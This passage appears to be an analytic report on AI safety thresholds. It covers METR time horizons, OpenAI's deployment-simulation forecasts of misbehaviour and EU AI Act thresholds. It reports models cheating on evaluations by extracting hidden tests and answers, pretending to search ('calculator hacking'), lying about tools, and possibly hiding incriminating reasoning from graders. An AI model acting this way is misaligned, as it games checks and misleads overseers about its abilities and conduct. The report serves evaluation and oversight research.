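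Time Horizon 1.1 has five tasks that take a person 16 hours or longer, and none over 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the times for these longer tasks are mostly guesses. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could report only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the point beyond which METR does not trust its task suite, not a statistical lower limit, since the interval extends well below it. The developer in the example could not tell from this result whether Mythos Preview had crossed the developer's 40-hour threshold. The suite could not have shown convincingly that any model had crossed it, because it contained no task that long.

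A developer could postpone the problem by stating the threshold as an 80% horizon, which falls among shorter tasks. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, far below the ceiling. However, this number would be less certain, because reasonable curves differ by a factor of about 2 on that model's 80% horizon and only about 1.5 on its 50% horizon.

### How to count cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

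METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but it could also discard the attempt or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, passing honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 1, those rates imply horizons of 5, 13 and 47 hours.

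The same three choices had an even larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below, though the interval reaches the threshold |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above, though the interval starts well below |
| Success | over 270 hours | none given | above |

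Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have completed the task honestly. This is reasonable for avoiding overstating its skill but risky for a threshold, because a capable model that cheats more will score lower and may not trigger safeguards. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining ones are typical, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success overstates how well the model does research. It would make more sense for a cyber threshold, since extracting hidden files is close to the ability being measured.

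METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A developer could deal with the disagreement in advance by committing to apply safeguards whenever any of the three methods puts a model over the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered that rule, probably as a false alarm given METR's other evidence. Evaluators could also close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. They would have to give every model the same instructions, because METR believes prompt wording affects how often models cheat. Any cheating that reviewers miss would still count as a pass.

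### Longer tasks and real research work

METR raised the upper limit of its time-horizon measure in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If so, a 40-hour threshold is now within the measurable range, and the newest models are almost exactly at it, where the choice of method is most likely to change whether a model falls above or below the threshold.

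The update also includes open-ended tasks, in which success depends on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A threshold based on such grades would need graders whose standards stay the same from year to year.

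OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents in actual research at the company rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. These estimates are crude, since each month has only two data points, but they are far below the working week that models reportedly manage on METR's suite. They also imply a doubling time of about five months, longer than METR's 3.6 months.

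*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can do, by a large and growing margin. METR had already warned on its tracker that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models.

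For a threshold on automated research, this difference matters more than any of METR's corrections. The developer in the example chose 40 hours because a week of independent work sounds dangerous, but a model that scores 40 hours on the suite may manage only a few hours of real work. If OpenAI published each model's success rate on its internal tasks, evaluators could compare that rate with the model's horizon and set the threshold accordingly. This is one of the safer kinds of field data to collect, because most failures on such tasks waste some of the company's time and computing power.

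### Why fixed tests wear out

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using another popular benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An audit had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some of the tests were faulty.

Both defects get worse as people keep using a benchmark. Problems and solutions spread online and end up in training data, and developers choose between versions of a model by their scores. Faulty items also matter more as models improve. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 problems have tests that reject correct solutions. Those tests cause a fifth of the 250 failures of a model that scores 50%, but two-thirds of the 75 failures of a model that scores 85%. Solving the problems correctly would earn at most 90%, so a model that passed a threshold of 92% would probably have memorised expected answers.

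Keeping test tasks private is a good defence against memorisation. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when it tests an open model on another company's servers, it requires the company to retain no data. It can also compare scores with and without the public tasks. Removing the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% for most models, but it lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The model may just be good at that type of task, in which case excluding them understates its ability.

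Keeping tasks secret doesn't raise a low ceiling or prevent cheating, and it makes faulty tasks harder for outsiders to find. New tasks can raise the ceiling and replace any that have leaked, but they also shift the scale, as Time Horizon 1.1 did. An evaluator could replace a quarter of the original tasks each year and run the previous year's models on the new ones, which would split the shift into smaller steps that are easier to measure. After four years, all the original tasks would be gone, and the link to the original threshold would depend on four successive conversions, each with its own error.

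## Predicting failure rates by simulating a release

Fixed tests become less useful over time, but everyday conversations with a chatbot keep giving its developer new test material. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) explains how OpenAI uses these conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave. The method, called deployment simulation, can replace part of a field test. The new model answers messages that real users sent, but no user receives its answers.

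### Replaying old conversations

The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer takes recent conversations with an earlier model, strips out identifying details and picks user messages at random. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
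4. For each known kind, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) counts the replies that show it. Their share of all replies is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the opening hours of three museums. GPT-5.4 gets the same request, and a grader checks whether the model claims to have looked up hours it made up.

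The researchers used about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of the user, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty. They excluded conversations with attached files, as well as all conversations from business customers, software developers using the API, Codex users and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The error rates below may not hold for those conversations.

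### Accuracy on the direction of change

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time. That figure comes from 12 correct predictions out of 13, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to nearly 100%. It also covers only the cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 cases (nine kinds of harmful content over three releases), the simulation got the direction right 20 times (74%). In the 14 cases with smaller changes, it was right eight times, little better than chance.

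When deciding on a release, a developer knows which changes the simulation predicts but not yet which rates will change a lot. Based on the rates in the paper, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. This 83% is closer to the accuracy a developer can expect.

OpenAI's existing test, a set of challenging prompts that earlier models had handled badly, got the direction right in 7 of the same 13 cases. Three of its six errors were ties on extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any of the prompts. The test could not detect a change in those three cases, but it did not predict one in the wrong direction.

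Only four of the 13 predictions concern GPT-5.4. The researchers made the other nine retrospectively, for models already in use. All four GPT-5.4 predictions were right, which would happen by chance one time in 16.

### Accuracy of the predicted rates

Williams and colleagues measure error as a ratio, so a forecast of 10 is off by a factor of 2 whether the real rate is 5 or 20. The table gives eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

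| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times too high |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
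| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 times too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release.

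The average error across the three releases was a factor of 1.75. For GPT-5.4 alone, the geometric mean of the 20 errors is also about 1.75, but the large error for calculator hacking raises the ordinary mean to about 2.6. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all the forecasts.

These averages are less impressive when compared with a much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's would have given a geometric mean error of about 1.8. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this baseline, but the results did not support it. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer in 8 of 11 such comparisons and correctly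 predicted that lying about tools would triple.

The timing also weakens the evidence a little. The team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But the pre-release forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or the challenging prompts.

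To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The users' messages then matched the real ones, so any remaining error came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Those differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate replies. They have since fixed it, but only forecasts for later models can show how much that helped.

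### Comparing a forecast with a release limit

Suppose a developer will hold back any model that harasses users in more than a set number of replies per 100,000, and the simulation predicts 10. With an error factor of 1.75, the real rate is between 10/1.75 and 10 × 1.75, or roughly 6 to 18. But 1.75 is a typical error, and five of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts missed by more. The table therefore also includes factors of 3.6, which covers all but one of the 20 forecasts, and 21, which covers them all.

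| Limit per 100,000 | Error factor 1.75 (6 to 18) | Error factor 3.6 (3 to 36) | Error factor 21 (0.5 to 210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | hold back | hold back | undecided |
| 5 | hold back | undecided | undecided |
| 12 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 25 | release | undecided | undecided |
| 50 | release | release | undecided |
| 250 | release | release | release |

A forecast like this is useful for limits on fairly common failures that do modest harm each time, provided the limit is far from the predicted rate. It cannot be used to enforce a rule that a new model may be at most 20% worse than its predecessor, because the typical error is much larger than 20%. It also cannot be used for capability thresholds for biological weapons or cyber attacks, because those depend on what a model could do for a determined attacker, which ordinary conversations don't show.

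The developer must also decide whether the limit applies to the model alone or to everything a user sees. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) predicted that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. That rate does not account for the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It says simulations have informed its deployment decisions but does not give a rate at which it would hold a model back.

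### Using past errors to set a margin

Comparing these forecasts with outcomes is calibration in the strict sense. Both are rates of replies flagged by the same graders, so their ratio shows how wrong the test was. Most test scores cannot be compared this way. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the challenging harassment prompts, but graders flagged only 0.063% of its replies in real use. To convert the test score into a real-use rate, the researchers had to fit a line through the results of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, that line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

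The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". A developer could use these scorecards to set its safety margin for the next release. GPT-5.4's real rate was above the forecast in 12 of 20 categories and below it in seven. All five errors larger than 1.75 were underestimates. Multiplying each forecast by 3.6 would have made it at least as high as the real rate in 19 categories. With that margin and a limit of 50 per 100,000, the developer would release a model only if its forecast was below about 14 per 100,000.

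If errors for the next model come from the same pool as these 20, each has about a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding the second-largest past error, which set the margin. The developer should therefore expect errors in about two of 20 categories to exceed the margin. This estimate assumes the errors are independent, but forecasts for one release share the same software, so one fault could affect many of them. For judging the effect of such shared faults, three releases are closer to three observations than to 60.

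Multiplying the higher of the simulated rate and the old model's rate by 3.6 would have covered the real rate in all 20 categories. For calculator hacking, the real rate was 35 per 100,000, and the old model's rate of 11 was much closer than the simulated rate of 1.7. The simulation was more accurate for flagged extremism, which rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and its estimate was within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate. The combined rule would raise more false alarms, and because it is based on the GPT-5.4 results, a developer would have to test it on later releases before trusting it.

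A developer can also measure some of the error before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, and its real rate was 56.0, about 1.5 times as high. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But across the nine kinds of content for which the paper gives these figures, the correction only reduces the typical error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

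People cannot detect errors from the scorecard if the graders make them in both measurements. If a grader misses half of all harassment, the forecast and the outcome may agree while both are half the true rate. To find such errors, people would have to check a sample of the replies, including ones the grader passed.

### New users, new habits and rare failures

Old conversations show how people used the old model. If the new one is better at programming, users may bring it longer and riskier projects. People who attack models also change their methods, and the old conversations contain only attacks tried on earlier models. Williams and colleagues found that the change in users' messages caused fairly small errors between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but those models are closely related. They warn against assuming the errors will stay small after a sudden change in what a model can do.

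Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during that time. A limit on the rate therefore has to specify the period over which the developer will measure it. The drift is also a reason to replay only the most recent conversations.

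The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. In early experiments, the team saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Still, the predicted rate of encouraging emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate. That might be because reliance builds up over a long exchange, though faults in the simulation could also explain it.

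OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000, behaviour at that rate appears once on average and not at all 37% of the time. By the 3/n rule from the driverless-car case, the developer would need about 600,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. On a hypothetical service with 100 million daily replies, it would happen 500 times a day.

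Forecasts just above that floor are also unreliable. GPT-5.4's extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to two or three flagged replies in a sample of about 200,000, so chance may explain much of the error. Chance cannot explain the error for calculator hacking, because about three flagged replies are consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 4 per 100,000, far below 35.

The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a higher minimum detectable rate. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They calculated that this would rule out only new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000, assuming the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times.

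Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations look risky. The developer replays 100,000 of those and 100,000 of the rest, and finds five failures among the risky ones and none among the others. The risky conversations then contribute 0.05 failures per 100,000 replies overall, which an ordinary sample of 200,000 would probably miss. But with no failures in 100,000 replies from the other 99%, the developer can only conclude that the failure rate there is below about 3 per 100,000, which is about 60 times as high. Oversampling can find rare failures where the developer already suspects them, but it cannot rule them out elsewhere. OpenAI has since announced a tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the most valuable conversations for safety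 evaluation.

### Agents and simulated tools

Replayed conversations rarely look like tests. In a check of whether transcripts appeared to come from an evaluation, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as evaluations. Replaying conversations should therefore avoid much of the gap between evaluation and production that Hsu and Arnesen found in warning tests.

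Tools make it harder to keep a simulation realistic. In the forum discussion, a reader asked what makes models suspect a test during a simulation, and a respondent pointed to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. These also happen in real use, which the respondent suggested is why models suspected a test slightly less often in simulations without simulated tools than in real use.

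An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. The simulating model could see what happened in the original task, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses, and read from network services but not change them.

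The researchers tested the simulation's realism by having GPT-5.4 try to pick the real version of a task over a simulated one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when that model had all four kinds. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell them apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a newer model might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

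OpenAI used the method on GPT-5.5 before release. Replaying internal coding tasks suggested that the new model would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as acting when the user had only asked a question. Both models had a rate of 0.01% at the second-highest level of severity, and neither reached the highest. The GPT-5.6 system card includes forecasts for ChatGPT and for internal use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the misbehaviours described in the card came from simulations.

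Simulating a network service's responses avoids the risk that the live cyber evaluations posed to outsiders, but it also limits what testers can find. A model that generates those responses from past examples has no basis for predicting how the real service would respond to an attack through an unknown flaw, as in the Hugging Face incident.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The graders in the June paper read models' written reasoning to detect misaligned behaviour. If Astra's graders also relied on it, some of the drop in flags may come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. METR warned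 in June that a sharp fall in observed misbehaviour could mean that models had learnt to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outsiders have no access to recent ChatGPT conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected from people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, the average prediction error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

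Individual predictions can be much further off than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same check on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who predicted 10 per 100,000 could say only that the real rate was probably between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. That is precise enough to identify a model that misbehaves in 1 reply in 100, but not to tell whether a model meets most of the limits in the table above.

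Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. The sampled conversations resemble agents' work very little, since about two-thirds had no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. Most outsiders also can't see a model's full written reasoning. Without it, Williams and colleagues' average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

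Public data may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for auditing alignment, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Petri is meant to provoke serious misconduct, so the agreement may mean that everyday failures predict serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may instead depend largely on everyday failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious ones. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching the judge to OpenAI's o3 barely changed the ranking, but a judge from another developer would have been a better check.

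Outsiders could run these simulations on any model available through an API, but they could not calculate their own error factors without knowing the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll could check WildChat only because they work at OpenAI. They encourage other developers to compare public conversations with their own private data, which would show outsiders how large a margin to allow for each company's models.

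## Laws that postpone or revise their own thresholds

A developer that simulates its releases can adjust its safety margin after each one. Legislators cannot amend a statute that often, and when they write it they know less about the models than the developers do. They can let somebody else change the threshold later, or they can postpone the duties attached to it. The EU has done both with its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

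### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

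A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it crosses the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

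A provider can still market a model that crosses the threshold, but it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider may contest the classification by trying to show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, based on factors such as how many businesses use it. The Act therefore allows both false alarms and misses to be corrected, but only if someone considers more than the computation used in training.

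### Why legislators chose training compute

According to the Act's recitals, which give the reasons for its provisions, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release. But legislators wanted a rule that would apply earlier. A developer can forecast training compute before it has a finished model to test. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

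Training compute is still only an indirect sign of risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. It also excludes the computation a model uses while working, even though a larger token budget can markedly improve a model's results on a cyber range without further training.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that systemic risk in the Act functions less as a concrete threshold for intervention than as a proxy for uncertainty about these models. That fairly describes the legal category, although the number attached to it is concrete. The number measures the size of a training run, and nobody derived it from a record of which models had caused harm.

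The threshold also becomes less suitable with time. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, so a developer could then reproduce the same ability while staying far below the threshold. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models with that ability would have to lower the threshold.

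Cheaper hardware creates pressure to raise the threshold. As computing costs fall, more companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, including models well behind the frontier. A regulator who wanted to single out the leading models would then need a higher threshold. That threshold would also single out the dangerous models only if the leading models were the only dangerous ones.

### The power to amend Article 51

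*Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, states that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could in principle supplement the compute threshold with a capability test.

The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted by the EU's two legislative bodies, the European Parliament and the Council. Either body can block the act within three months of receiving it, and either can extend that period by three months. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. They can also revoke it at any time.

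The Commission appears not to have changed the 10²⁵ threshold by December 2026. The AI Act's main amending law, which took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 51, and an unofficial copy of *Article 51* saved in August still has the same figure. There was little time for a later change to take effect, because a delegated act sent to Parliament and the Council after September would normally still have been in its objection period at the end of the year.

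Article 51 sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold and specifies no measurement that would oblige it to act. In that respect it resembles the cyber threshold that Anthropic left open in its scaling policy. But the EU's threshold already has a value, so a rule remains in force even if the Commission does nothing.

Updating a threshold to reflect the state of the art also affects safety. The European Commission says updates are meant to keep singling out the most advanced models. Suppose it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because dozens of models had passed 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would lose the presumption, although its capabilities had not changed. That would be reasonable if defences against such models had improved, but otherwise the Commission would have adjusted the threshold to the number of models on the market rather than to the harm they could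 do.

### High-risk duties that waited for standards

The EU's other deferral concerns AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use. One group, listed in Annex III, includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, biometric identification and the administration of justice. Another consists of products, such as medical devices, that are already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and of AI components that keep such products safe.

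The Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not set an acceptable error rate for a recruitment tool. European standardisation bodies write technical standards that are supposed to turn these general requirements into criteria a company can check. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

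The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a change that, in the European Parliament's summary, linked the timeline for high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the duties would have started after a Commission decision confirming that adequate support existed, so publishing a standard would not have been enough. Companies would then have had six months to comply for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the proposal also set backstop dates on which the duties would start even without such a decision.

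The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, dropped the Commission decision and kept the backstops as fixed dates.

| High-risk systems | Original start | November 2025 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
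| Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is sixteen months for the first group and twelve for the second. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

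Under the proposal, a Commission decision on 1 October 2026 would have started the Annex III duties on 1 April 2027, eight months before the date in the final law. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the backstop would have come first. The final law removed the possibility of an early start but provided dates that companies can plan around.

Companies also take part in writing standards, and they have less reason to help finish them if delays postpone their own duties. With a fixed date, a company that stalls risks having to comply without guidance. The proposal's backstops would have limited the incentive to stall but not removed it.

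The standards may not be ready by the fixed dates. The European Union added a recital stating that the Commission should have support in place in time, but the law does not move the dates again if the Commission fails to do so. Legislators would have to pass another amendment. They have already passed one under pressure from a deadline days away, which gives companies some reason to expect another postponement.

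### What developers can do during the delay

The postponed requirements cover record-keeping, technical documentation, accuracy and robustness. During the delay, regulators will therefore receive less information to help them judge whether a standard is too strict or too lenient. The Omnibus also gives EU countries an extra year, until August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies develop and test AI before selling it.

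A system already lawfully on the market when the postponed high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified that selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change.

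This gives developers a reason to release before the deadline and then avoid large changes. Timing a release this way is a form of adaptation, because it changes which systems the rule covers without making any of them safer. Koopman worried that an update to a driverless car might invalidate its earlier safety record. The Omnibus sensibly requires fresh compliance after a significant change, but a developer may postpone a useful redesign to keep a system exempt.

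### Testing high-risk systems on real people

Article 60 allows a company to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it. The company submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

The test may last only as long as its purpose requires, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

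*Article 61* requires participants to give informed consent before they take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but these tests must not harm the people involved. The consent rules, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also require the company to tell participants how to ask it to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

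A company may run the test only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend the test until it can, or end it. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system, and it remains liable for damage.

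These conditions make field testing safer but also limit what it can reveal. Suppose a company tests a recruitment tool on 1,000 consenting applicants a month for the full twelve months and finds no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, the serious error rate is probably below 3 in 12,000, or one in 4,000. This is useful evidence about common errors, but applicants who agree to a trial may differ from those who refuse. The test also provides little evidence of how much harm an error would do once nobody was there to reverse it.

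Article 60 originally covered only Annex III systems. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, and created Article 60a for products under Section B, which covers cars, aircraft and now machinery. The Commission had proposed a voluntary scheme for Section B products based on written agreements between itself and interested countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing*. In the final version, each country decides whether to allow real-world testing of these products, writes its own framework and notifies the Commission.

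Article 60a carries over the conditions on duration, consent and oversight, along with the duty to stop, but not the condition that people must be able to reverse the system's decisions. This removes the most protective condition from the tests most likely to injure someone. The consent rule does not make up for this, because it protects participants but not passers-by. The omission is understandable, since nobody can reverse a collision, and the national frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety.

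The delay also gives companies less reason to test Annex III systems in a formal trial under Article 60. Such a trial requires a plan, approval and consent, but until December 2027 a company can sell a recruitment tool without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. Under the AI Act alone, selling the tool may therefore be easier than testing it, although other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to the sale.

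### Whether Article 60 covers a laboratory's evaluations

Article 60 would probably not have applied to the cyber evaluations that reached real systems in 2026. It covers high-risk AI systems, meaning products with a particular use on the Act's lists. A general-purpose model is not such a system, and testing how well it attacks computer networks does not test it for any listed use. Article 60 would apply if a developer built a recruitment assistant on its model and tried it on real applicants before release.

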